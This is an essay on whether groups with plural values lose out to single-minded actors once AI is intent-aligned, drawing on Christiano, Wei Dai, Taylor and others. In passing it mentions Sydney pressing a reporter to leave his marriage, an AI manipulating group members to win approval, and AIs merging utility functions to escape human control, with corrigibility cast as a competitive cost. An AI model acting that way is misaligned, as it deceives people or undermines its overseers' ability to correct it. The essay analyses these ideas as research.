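# Are groups with many values at a disadvantage when AI does what its principal intends?

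## Who an aligned AI serves, and why groups raise a problem

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body the AI acts for, such as a customer, a company or a government. Most work on alignment concerns how to build such an AI. If that work succeeds, a further question is who gains an advantage over whom. A person with complicated values would no longer have to spell them out, and so would seem to compete on equal terms with a person who wants only money. But the members of a state, firm or coalition want different things, and some procedure has to turn their wishes into an instruction before the AI has anything to carry out. Whether this extra step puts groups at a disadvantage against single-minded rivals is disputed.

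### Intent alignment and principals

The definition goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the same idea by a more specific name, intent alignment.

The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was only mistaken about what that was. (Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be pursuing the thing H actually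 wants, which is oranges.) An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask, weighing how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be.

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise" and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than the word "trying". He considered working out what that phrase means to be part of the alignment problem.

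The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal delegates a decision to an agent who may have other interests and often knows more. LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. On his account, the principal can be the user, the designer, the company the system acts for or, on a wider reading, anyone the system affects.

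*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 according to Fortune (2026), names three kinds of principal for Claude models: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude is meant to give each appropriate trust and weight, an arrangement the document calls the principal hierarchy. Anthropic ranks helpfulness below safety and ethics, so Claude is not a pure case of intent alignment. The hierarchy helps when an operator and a user want different things, but it helps much less when the operator is a company whose five directors disagree, because all five have the same role.

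A company like that is a collective principal, meaning a principal with several members who need some procedure to combine their intentions into one. A unitary actor is a competitor whose goals come from one person, or from a group whose members agree so closely that they need no such procedure.

### The old worry about simple goals

An older worry is that people with simple, measurable goals will get more out of machines than people with subtle ones, because simple goals are easier to give to a machine. This worry isn't specific to groups.

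Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning favors goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches, see which ones work, and do more of those. Trial and error is not much use for helping Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no result comes back the next week to show whether the help was good. Christiano gives other pairs: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's effective control over resources. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it lets people search over a huge number of strategies, but only where there is a score to search against.

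He expected the effect to extend to whole institutions. Corporations would maximise measured profit and police forces would reduce complaints, but both would drift from what people wanted from them. States that tried to slow the process would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He thought subtle values would lose influence because nobody could write them down as a target.

But Christiano presented all this as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and the situation is quite different if we succeed. Suppose one person wants only money, and another wants her children to do well, her town to stay worth living in and her old age to be interesting. Writing out a full objective for a machine would take the first person a line and the second a book, and the book would have gaps. With an intent-aligned AI, both can give the same instruction, "do what I want". It points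 the AI to the person's wishes without describing them, so its length doesn't depend on how complex they are. The *de dicto* reading matters here because an AI that pursues "what she wants" under that description will keep correcting its understanding of her wishes and will not settle on the first measurable stand-in.

A short pointer does not guarantee equal service, though. Christiano counts knowledge of H as part of the assistant's ability, not its alignment. There is more to know about her than about him, so her AI may have to ask more questions and will probably make more mistakes. She also may not be able to keep up with a rival who already knows exactly what he wants and can start on it today.

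### Strategy-stealing and flexible influence

Christiano's answer to that last difficulty is the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means adopting the one your opponent would have used.

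Flexible influence means resources and power whose use can be decided later. It includes money, computing power, land, security and political standing, but not a warehouse full of paperclips. The idea is that nearly every large ambition starts with the same steps. An AI that wants to make paperclips will first seek energy, factories and protection from interference. People who haven't yet decided what future they want can seek these too, and decide later how to use them.

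The usual illustration gives humans 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI 1%. Let the humans split into 99 coalitions with 1% each. There are now 100 players of equal size. If all of them follow the AI's strategy, and the game treats equal players alike, then each has the same expected share of the final total. The shares add up to one, so each player can expect 1/100 of it and the human coalitions together can expect 99/100. They might do better still by joining forces to shut the AI down. Nothing in the calculation depends on any coalition knowing what it finally wants. (Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, has given a more formal argument about coalitions.)

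Christiano offered this as an assumption for use in other arguments, and discussed eleven ways it could fail. The most obvious is a failure of alignment, because humans who need AI to think of a strategy cannot match it if their own AI will not work for them. Another weakness is that the illustration treats each of the 99 coalitions as one player with one strategy, although each contains a great many people, and leaves out how those people come to act as one.

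### Value-neutrality

Strategy-stealing between rivals who both have aligned AI also requires the AI to be about equally good at serving different ends. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, tried to make this precise. An optimisation procedure (a method for finding good actions) is value-neutral relative to a set of objectives if giving all of them access to it leaves the distribution of resources among them unchanged.

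He also proposed a way to measure it. The gain for each objective is the expected value when the procedure works for that objective, minus the expected value if the procedure did nothing. The measure is the standard deviation of these gains across all the objectives, in comparable units. If the procedure produces a gain of 10 for both the man who wants money and the woman with the long list, the standard deviation is 0 and the procedure is neutral between them. If her gain is only 2, the standard deviation is 4, and resources will tend to shift to him over time.

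An AI can be aligned and still fail this test, as a comment on Hubinger's post pointed out. Hubinger's concern was an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want but is not very good at working out what that is. Such an AI would push hard on the values that are easy to specify and neglect the others, which brings back the earlier worry in a milder form. One reader asked why people could not tell the AI to hold back on the values it understands until it understands the rest. That seems a fair suggestion, though less so if those people are in a race and have no time to spare.

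Hubinger's measure of value-neutrality will show a large spread even for an intuitively neutral procedure if the set of objectives includes some that nobody can achieve, such as building perpetual motion machines (a commenter's example). He described his formula as a starting point and left experiments for later work. Value-neutrality is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, and anyone who says that intent alignment puts simple and complicated values on an equal footing is assuming that the AI is close to value-neutral.

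### The alliance and the owner

In an invented example, an alliance of seven equal members, acting jointly, competes with a single owner. Both sides use the same AI, which is intent-aligned and close to value-neutral. Both have the same total resources, so each member brings a seventh of what the owner has. If the symmetry in the strategy-stealing argument held fully, each side could expect to end up with half of whatever they are competing for. If the alliance got less, the cause would have to be that it has seven members instead of one.

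The owner tells the AI to do what he wants. The alliance's instruction to do what *we* want is just as short, but it is unclear what "what we want" refers to. For example, four members may want to build a port on a shared coast while three want the coast left alone. These are plural values, meaning ends held by different members that cannot all be fully served at once.

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) model the general case in *The self-unalignment problem*. Their H consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. Aggregation here means any procedure that makes one decision out of many wishes, such as voting, bargaining or delegation. They argue that "what H wants" could then mean at least three things.

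It could mean the output of H's existing decision mechanism, in which case the alliance votes four to three and the AI builds the port. Kulveit and Hadshar object that this will systematically neglect some of the parts, and that a clever AI might learn to win approval by changing how the parts interact, for instance by influencing the three members who voted no. It could also mean what the individual parts want, in which case the AI has seven sets of wishes and no way to satisfy them all. If it invents its own method of weighing them, it may well override the vote the members agreed to hold. Or it could mean the output of a Pareto-optimal procedure, one whose result can't be improved for one member without making another worse off. A smaller port with payments to the three objectors might qualify. So might a full-sized port with larger payments, or no port and payments from the objectors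 to the other four, and the members will disagree about which to choose.

So "what we want" has no settled meaning until a procedure gives it one, and members can fight over which procedure to use. The AI can't remove this problem, however skilled or well-intentioned it is. It can buy oranges once it learns that H prefers them, because H already has a preference. The alliance's members have seven preferences between them, but the alliance has none of its own unless the members have done something to create one.

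Kulveit and Hadshar used Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as a real-world example. Sydney declared its love to a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his marriage, which most observers took as plain misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar suggested that part of Microsoft probably craved attention, while another part worried about bad publicity and another cared about shareholder value. Whether Sydney had done what Microsoft wanted depended on whose wishes counted and how one combined them. They claimed only that almost any behaviour could pass as aligned on some reading without a stated way of combining the wishes, not that Sydney really was aligned.

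### Complexity and plurality

The complexity of someone's values is separate from the plurality of the people who hold them. The owner in the example may care about music, his grandchildren, the fate of a river and his standing among his neighbours, and still give clear orders. The seven members may each want one simple thing, yet be unable to give any order because those seven things conflict. A religious community may hold an intricate set of values that all its members share, and it then counts as a unitary actor for the purposes of competition.

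LaCroix similarly places the failure to capture a principal's true goals on an "objectives axis" and the diversity of the relevant people on a separate "principals axis". He argues that progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. A system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, and still serve some principals at the expense of others. Intent alignment, if it works, handles the complexity of a principal's goals, but it was never designed to handle differences among principals.

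One objection is that a single person is divided too, so the line is not so sharp. Kulveit and Hadshar apply their model to individual humans first, and one of their examples is a person whose wish to be more productive at work competes with family, sport and friends. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, and it means the owner also has an aggregation problem.

The owner's situation differs from the alliance's in practice. He settles his inner conflicts himself, and nobody of equal standing can overrule his orders. If he changes his mind, the AI follows the newer order. In the alliance, the three members who lost the vote on the port have the same standing as the four who won it, and they may have good reason to keep contesting the result.

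The same problem could also arise inside a group. Suppose the alliance asks its AI to replace the vote with a cleverer form of bargaining. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that if each part has to divide limited thinking between working out its own values and understanding the world, the parts whose values are easy to compute may gain a systematic advantage. The member who wants only money could then do well at the expense of the other six, even if the alliance as a whole competed well against the owner.

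### Suspected costs and rival views

The alliance might do worse than the owner for three reasons. The most obvious is aggregation delay, the time spent waiting for the seven to decide before acting. The alliance's instructions may also be contested, because members can disagree about what they decided, or inconsistent, because even an orderly vote can produce circular preferences, as the voting paradoxes show. Finally, a rival may be able to exploit any doubt about whose intent the AI serves, for example by persuading one member to challenge an order the others consider settled.

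People disagree about how much these difficulties matter. One view is that they are serious and compound, so single-minded actors outcompete groups even when everyone has equally good AI. A second view, which builds on the strategy-stealing assumption, is that a group's members can agree to gather flexible influence first and argue about its use afterwards. A third view is that groups have advantages that outweigh the difficulty of deciding together, with the long record of states and firms as evidence.

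## The case that single-minded actors outcompete groups

People who hold the first view start from a puzzle about size. Many industries reward it, because a large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales and a network is worth more to each user as others join. Yet companies tend to grow to a certain size and then stop. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, offered an explanation in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* and drew a prediction from it about companies and countries that run on AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

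### Why organisations stop growing

His explanation is that the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Much of this cost exists because people in an organisation want different things. Managers have to check on their staff, the staff put effort into looking busy, and people hold back information that would weaken their position. Economists call the core of this the principal-agent problem.

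Friction between workers can limit a firm's growth. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker adds 100 to a firm's output and each pair of workers reduces it by 1 through checking and quarrelling. A firm with n workers has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so its net output is 100n − n(n−1)/2. This peaks at about 100 workers and then falls, because each new worker adds less than the extra friction takes away. If the loss per pair falls from 1 to 0.2, the peak moves to about 500 workers, and if it falls to zero, output rises with every worker added.

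Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because making a separate contract for every small job is expensive. That raises the question of why the whole economy isn't one giant firm. One answer is that a department head who builds up his own department at the company's expense will usually beat a colleague who spends her budget on the company's work. Outside competition curbs this, but only slowly. On this account, the difficulty of keeping members to a common purpose limits the size of any organisation, from a firm to an empire, and inventions that reduce that difficulty, such as written law and the telegraph, allow larger organisations to survive.

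### An organisation that answers to one person

Wei Dai argues that a company that replaced its staff with AIs all intent-aligned to the chief executive would avoid almost all the internal costs that come from differing values. Nick Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a project run by such a system would have no disgruntled employees for its competitors to bribe.

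One of the main advantages of a single-minded actor is that its parts can share information honestly. Suppose a company sells a design that costs nothing to copy, and one buyer would pay 10 for it while another would pay 4. If the company knew this, it could charge each buyer slightly less than their maximum and sell to both. But buyers have a reason to understate what they would pay, so the company has to pick one price. It earns 10 if it charges 10 and 8 if it charges 4, so it charges 10 and the second buyer goes without. Two divisions run by copies of the same AI can ask each other what the design is worth and expect an honest answer.

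Mergers between monopolies bring a similar gain. A steel monopolist sells above cost to a car monopolist, who then adds its own mark-up, so they sell fewer cars than would be best for them both. If they merge, the steel division can sell to the car division at cost. Human-run firms can gain this way too, but the merged firm also has more internal friction because it is larger. Looking only at output, Wei Dai did not see why, with that friction gone, "it wouldn't be best to have (copies of) one AGI control everything".

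Finally, he argues that a government that foresees this could nationalise its productive resources and put them under one AGI, which might answer to a supreme leader or to a small, highly coordinated group. He thinks such a country could outcompete any that refuses to do the same and has no offsetting advantage. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed to an earlier paper in which Carl Shulman described a similar race between countries that run emulated human brains. Shulman suggested that a large enough gain in productivity could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power, and that other nations might drop their own restrictions to avoid this. Wei Dai thought AGI would go further than emulations, because a company that picks the best emulation for each job ends up with staff with different values, whereas copies of one AGI can probably specialise and still share the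 same values.

How strongly Wei Dai's argument counts against a group depends on where in the group friction occurs. In the contest between the alliance and the owner, both sides can staff their factories with AIs that share one goal, so neither faces the old difficulty of managing thousands of employees. The alliance still has friction among its seven members. Wei Dai's argument allows for a small group at the top, so it counts only weakly against an alliance whose members have agreed on one instruction to one AI. It counts more strongly against an alliance in which each member keeps a separate AI, because those AIs will haggle and withhold information on behalf of seven different people, perhaps more skilfully than people do. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a country where every citizen and firm has its own AI.

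### Differing values and complicated plans

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, found the post's argument quite compelling but doubted that differing values caused most of the trouble. In his experience of large companies, his goals had not differed from the company's, but its plan was so large and complex that he couldn't easily understand it. Workers with perfectly aligned motives would have the same difficulty. In the invented firm above, this difficulty is the cost of 0.2 per pair that remains after AI has removed the rest, and it still keeps the firm from growing beyond 500 workers.

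*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* makes a case that supports Shah. In one of its examples, people who make doilies know that customers exist somewhere but have trouble finding them, even though nobody's aims conflict. According to the essay, information problems like this become more of a bottleneck as long-distance communication gets cheaper, because people used to coordinate mostly in small groups that met face to face.

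Wei Dai replied that such costs, however large, need not limit the size of an organisation. He borrowed an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division of a company works like a separate firm and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would create value. Such a company loses little by being large, since a division that gains nothing from the others can ignore them. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would lose the information gained from watching some firms succeed and others fail. Wei Dai answered that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss account, and the company could close any division that lost money. Shah thought this was a good point, though he had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, leaving the company nothing to replace it with.

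By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other kind. Wei Dai still had some doubt. Hanson had once written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and had not replied when Wei Dai asked which other factors he meant. Neither side had measurements, and both argued from experience of office life and other people's lists of what goes wrong in companies. It is therefore still unclear how much friction would remain in a company of perfectly loyal AIs.

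### Hayek's case for local decisions

Shah's difficulty is an old one in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary local knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is hard to put into words. If he is right, a country run by one AI will make bad decisions no matter how loyal the AI is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken Hayek's objection.

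Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Each party puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café still has it if talks with head office break down, so she can expect a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

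Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that she could realise without headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out the part that is the same either way, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them. The first is larger when

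λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could realise 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable to meet the condition.

The model captures Hayek's point by treating the manager's local knowledge as an asset that only she can hold. As long as that knowledge can't be transferred, the café is worth nothing to headquarters without her, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that local ownership is then better. Once AI can record her knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition above applies again.

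Attention is a separate limit. If there are N cafés and headquarters can only keep track of K of them, and the managers are all alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if λ is above 6.2 when the head office can follow two cafés, but that threshold falls to about 1.24 when it can follow all ten. More processing power therefore makes central control worthwhile in many cases where it wasn't before.

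The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and moved decisions about stock to the centre. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These examples fit the model, but retail chains may have grown for other reasons, and none of the cases involves an AI that can do all of a manager's thinking. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, for example where situations are rare and data scarce, where a fast reaction matters, or where the law requires a human. They think such cases will cover a shrinking share of the economy. Goldfarb's published response, *Artificial intelligence and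 decentralization*, credits their framework with highlighting centralisation as a possibility.

The model gives some reason to think that AI will reduce both the costs Shah had in mind and those that come from differing values. But it treats headquarters as having a single set of interests and leaves out how its owners reach decisions, so the equations are the same whether the owner is one person, a cooperative or a democratic state. The result therefore favours central control over scattered control, but it doesn't show that one person at the centre will do better than a group.

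### Competition between countries

Even if a country under one AI were more productive, other countries would not necessarily have to copy it. Shah asked what countries compete on, since an inefficient firm goes bankrupt but an inefficient country can carry on for a long time if nobody invades it. Its voters might replace the government, but competition to please voters didn't seem very dangerous to him. He was more worried that a government could gain so much power through AI that its own people could no longer control it.

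Wei Dai answered that inefficient countries would survive but control a shrinking share of the world's resources, and eventually of resources beyond Earth. Shah replied that this kind of competition has no natural feedback, so governments would respond to it only if they thought far ahead and trusted the argument. Wei Dai then listed more immediate pressures: some governments are already authoritarian and lean towards central control, leaders and voters want power and prestige for their country, and countries sometimes go to war. Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards centralisation.

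Wei Dai also recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake theirs. He admitted that the example is a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he was doing. The only opposing force he saw was political resistance within some countries to concentrated power. He thought those countries would have little influence in the long run if they resisted successfully but grew much more slowly as a result.

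How far a group falls behind depends on whether friction lowers its growth rate or reduces its resources only once. Suppose the alliance and the owner each start with half of all resources, and the owner's grow by 10% a year while the alliance's grow by 9%. The owner then has about 61% of the total after 50 years and about 86% after 200. If the alliance instead loses a tenth of its resources settling disputes at the start, but then grows as fast as the owner, it keeps about 47% of the total indefinitely. The first case fits Wei Dai's prediction much better.

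### Merging and compromise

Actors with different goals might also get some of the benefits of unity by combining. In the same post, Wei Dai mentions an earlier suggestion of his that AGIs may coordinate far more easily than people can, for instance by merging their utility functions. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. If one AI scores outcomes by U₁ and another by U₂, they could build a joint successor that maximises

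wU₁ + (1−w)U₂,

where the weight w reflects what each brings to the deal.

Merging is attractive because nobody has to enforce the agreement afterwards. Suppose two AIs are in dispute over a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 of it. Each would get 30 on average from a war and 50 from an even split, so they should split it. But if either could use its half to seize the rest later, neither can trust the split. Merging avoids this problem because there are no longer two sides that could betray each other. The two AIs still have to bargain over the weight w, though, and a simple weighted sum can go badly for one of them. If the first AI's goal turns out to need few resources and the second's needs many, the successor may put everything into the first.

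A corrigible AI, meaning one that its humans can switch off or alter, would find it harder to merge like this, because its partner could not be sure that those humans would leave the merged system alone. Corrigibility is widely considered a safety feature, but it could leave an AI with fewer allies. Wei Dai, in a comment on Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), saw a more general tension between corrigibility and long-term competitiveness. People make mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't.

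This disadvantage affects the owner as well as the alliance, since both want to stay in control of their AI. It mainly helps a rival AI that answers to nobody. The owner still has one advantage over the alliance, because he can decide alone to give up control for the sake of a merger. The alliance would need its members' agreement, and a later majority might want the control back.

Christiano listed a related problem ninth among eleven possible failures of strategy-stealing, though he also offered answers to it. Values that are easy to state are easier to compromise between. Two owners who both want money can settle a dispute by agreeing on a number. Alliance members who want a port and those who want the coast left alone have to agree on where the port goes, how large it may grow and what happens if the birds leave. Each member will also worry that the wording misses something she cares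 about.

This is primarily a problem of complexity, so it would also affect a single person with complicated values. But a group with plural values faces it more often, because its members have to compromise with each other before they can make a deal with anyone else. Several single-minded owners might form a bloc while the group is still working out its own position.

### Avoidable losses and real disadvantages

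Competition can leave a party worse off in two ways. In an arms race, both sides end up poorer than if they had both kept small arsenals, so both would sign a treaty if they could trust it. A party can also lose because of what it values. Suppose one side wants only to expand and spends everything it captures on expanding faster, while the other wants to keep some of what it captures to live on. A treaty would not help, because the first side is already getting what it wants. The only protection against such a side may be to stop it from becoming powerful.

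Friction inside a group resembles an arms race in that all the members would be better off agreeing early, but they can end it without their rival's consent. If the seven members spend a year arguing and end up with a small port, all of them would have preferred to agree on the same port on the first day. The owner gains from their quarrel but can't stop them from settling it, so better procedures could in principle remove the loss.

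Part of the friction is harder to remove. The members may all prefer some agreement to none but want different ones, so each has a reason to hold out for a better one. They may also value having a say. An alliance that lets objectors speak, publishes its reasons and allows decisions to be reopened spends time on things its members want, so they would not see all of that time as wasted. If this makes the alliance slower than the owner, its values put it at a real disadvantage. A better procedure might reduce the delay, but removing it entirely would mean giving up some of what the members wanted from an alliance.

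### What the view has to assume

Wei Dai's prediction about countries depends on some countries refusing to centralise, or being unable to. If many countries have AI of similar strength, each of them can work out that central control gives an advantage and adopt it. They would all become more centralised, but none would gain on the others for that reason alone. To dominate the rest, a country would need a head start, better AI, or rivals that did not centralise.

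A group that does copy its rival may remain a group only in name. If the seven members hand all control to one of them, their combined resources can keep up with the owner's, but the other six members' wishes count only if that member chooses to honour them. People who hold the first view can count this as a victory for single-minded actors too, since competition would have turned the group into one.

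The members could instead keep their shared control and put everything they own under one AI with one agreed instruction. They would then gain nearly all the owner's economies of scale, and their remaining disadvantage would be the difficulty of agreeing on that instruction and keeping to it. Anyone who still expects the owner to win must believe that seven people cannot do this without losing too much time or giving up their equal say.

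## The case that groups can gain power first and decide its use later

The seven members may not need to share a final goal before they instruct their AI. On the second view, which builds on the strategy-stealing assumption, each member only needs to prefer more influence to less. The four who want a port and the three who want the coast left alone can all use money, computing power and security. They can tell the AI to gather these things, start on the same day as the owner, and argue about the coast after the competition is over.

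In the comments on his essay, Christiano described how an AI would carry out such an instruction. It would look for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals, get its users into a good position, and then ask them what to do next. An AI could do this even if it knew nothing else about what its users want. This suits a divided group, because the AI can start work before the members settle their disagreement.

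The members do have to agree on some limits first. Wei Dai raised the case of a rival that gains resources useful to itself by using up ones people will need later. People who copy the rival find out too late what they have destroyed. He set this worry aside because Christiano meant the approach only for an interim period, perhaps a thousand years, which would end before anyone had used most of the universe's resources. But a coast can disappear much sooner. If dredging it is the quickest way to raise money this year, the three members who want to protect it will lose it before the group discusses how to use its power. So the members have to agree on a list of things the AI may not use up and include it in the first instruction.

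### Taylor's argument about coalitions

Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* formalizes the idea that a large coalition can keep its share by copying its rivals. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares always add up to one. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if it treats all players alike, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

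Her main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the shares on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

Suppose a rival controls three of twelve players. The other nine form three teams of three, and each team copies the rival's way of choosing. As with the 99 coalitions in Christiano's illustration, symmetry gives each of the four teams an equal expected share, so the nine players can expect three quarters of the total. The teams make their random choices separately, so, as Taylor points out, the large coalition needs no more internal coordination than the rival has. This is useful because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round.

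Each team of three has to act as one, though, and this matters a lot for the alliance. Suppose the alliance and the owner each hold seven of the fourteen equal units of resources in their contest. The theorem then guarantees the alliance half of the total, but the team that copies the owner has to contain all seven of the alliance's members. The proof assumes that they can act together as closely as the owner's own units do. The argument is more helpful to a large population facing a small rival, because each team only has to be as big as the rival.

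The guarantee is also weaker for coalitions whose size falls between fractions like one half and two thirds. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half the shares. Taylor herself saw a problem with copying a rival's actions, because the best way for a player to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. The coalition would have to copy the rival's way of turning circumstances into a plan, and she wasn't sure how to extract that from the rival's behaviour. Christiano's answer is that the coalition's AI doesn't need to watch the rival, because it can find a plan by whatever method the rival's AI would use.

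### Splitting up as a fallback

If the members can't act as one, each can take her own resources and leave. She then has an AI that answers only to her, and the alliance becomes seven unitary actors. They lose only what they would have gained from size. This is why Christiano thinks the efficiency gains of a large coalition limit how serious the problem can be.

Suppose output equals resources raised to the power 1.2, and each member has one unit. Seven members who pool their resources produce 7^1.2, or about 10.3, while seven working separately produce 7 in total, so splitting up reduces output by 32%. The exponent of 1.2 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The members could also split only partly, with the four who want the port forming one bloc and the three who don't forming another.

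| Exponent | Output if united | Loss from splitting into 4 and 3 | Loss from splitting into 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 7.7 | 3% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 10.3 | 13% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 29% | 62% |
| 2 | 49.0 | 49% | 86% |

With an exponent of 1.2, two blocs of four and three would produce about 9.0 in total if the members of each bloc agree. The alliance should therefore stay together if quarrels reduce its output by 10%, since it would still produce 9.3. If they reduce it by 20%, to 8.3, the members would do better in two blocs but worse as seven separate actors, who would produce 7 in total. If they reduce it by 40%, to 6.2, even a full split would be better than staying together. So the alliance never needs to lose more than 32% of its potential output, however badly its members get on.

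That figure covers a single round of production. If both sides reinvest what they make, the owner's lead grows each round. Some contests also reward size far more than this one. To prove another theorem, Taylor used a game in which the players who pick the most popular action share everything. If the owner's seven units all pick the same action out of a hundred, while the seven members each pick at random, the members together can expect less than 1% of the total. The option to split up helps little in a war or in a race for a single patent.

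Members also have to be able to leave with a share of the group's resources. Money and computing power are easy to divide, but an army or a port is not, and citizens can't each take a share of their state and leave. Even where a split is possible, the members have to agree on who takes what.

Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which one faction gains influence through manoeuvres that the others can't copy. He thinks a group needs to be able to set up a different parliament in that case. This option can be valuable even if nobody uses it, because the others would abandon a faction that pushed too hard.

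### Lotteries

Christiano suggests several ways for a group to keep the advantages of size without agreeing on goals. Each has to keep members who expect a fight over the winnings from preparing for it now, for example by hiding resources from each other. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. The members can act on this only if they agree early enough on how to share the winnings.

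One such rule is a lottery among the seven in which the winner controls everything. The winner is a unitary actor with the full 10.3 units of output, so each member's expected output is 10.3/7, or about 1.48, compared with 1 if she leaves. A member who values output in direct proportion to its amount should accept.

The members can also hold the draw later, after they have gathered resources together. This gives them time to become wiser and to make bargains before anyone knows who will win. A member who wants the port might promise to spare the northern bay if she wins, and in return her opponents might promise to allow a small harbour if one of them wins.

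Many people would still refuse the lottery, because a second million is worth less to them than the first. A member whose benefit grows as the square root of her share values a sure seventh of the total at √(1/7), or 0.38, but a one-in-seven chance of everything at only 1/7 × √1, or 0.14. The gains from size in this example are too small to change her mind. If she would produce one unit alone, the group would have to produce 49 units together before she preferred the lottery, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the table. If the members instead divided half of the total equally and drew lots for the rest, the arrangement would be worth 0.34 to her, much closer to the value of the sure seventh but still below it.

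Other members will see it the opposite way. Someone who wants the whole coast untouched may see no value in protecting a seventh of it, so she would prefer a one-in-seven chance of full control to a guaranteed share.

A lottery also takes away the losers' say, which a member may value for its own sake. For this reason, citizens of a democracy would probably reject a draw that made one of them absolute ruler, even if every citizen had the same chance. Better odds or a bigger prize would not meet their objection.

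### Dividing the proceeds

The members can instead gather influence jointly, divide it, and negotiate over its uses afterwards. Each then gets 1.48 units for certain. This is the best of the three options for the member with the square-root benefit, who values it at 1.21, compared with 1 for going alone and 0.46 for the full lottery.

Later negotiations can give each group more of what it values than its share alone would provide. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both sides feeling that the world is a better place. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Two groups may also find one use of resources that satisfies both. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could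 create a society whose members have plenty of each.

But people with similar interests may have less to trade than people with very different ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other. The alliance's quarrel over the coast is hard to settle by trade because both factions want the same place for incompatible uses. Forethought also expects small gains from trade between people who always want more resources and whose best uses for them are highly specific. Such people often lose nothing in expected value from a lottery, so a group may need different arrangements for different members.

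Payments can help before a decision too. Lazrak and Zhang (2023), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, model a committee whose members make binding promises to pay each other if a vote goes a certain way. Suppose a joint shipyard would bring three members a gain of 8 each and cause the other four a loss of 3 each. The total gain would be 12, but the committee would reject the shipyard by four votes to three. If the three together promise to pay 4 units to each of the others if the shipyard is approved, all seven come out ahead. In the model, members who gain more also pay those who gain less, and the outcome is efficient. But the model allows more than one set of promises, so the members can still haggle over who pays how much.

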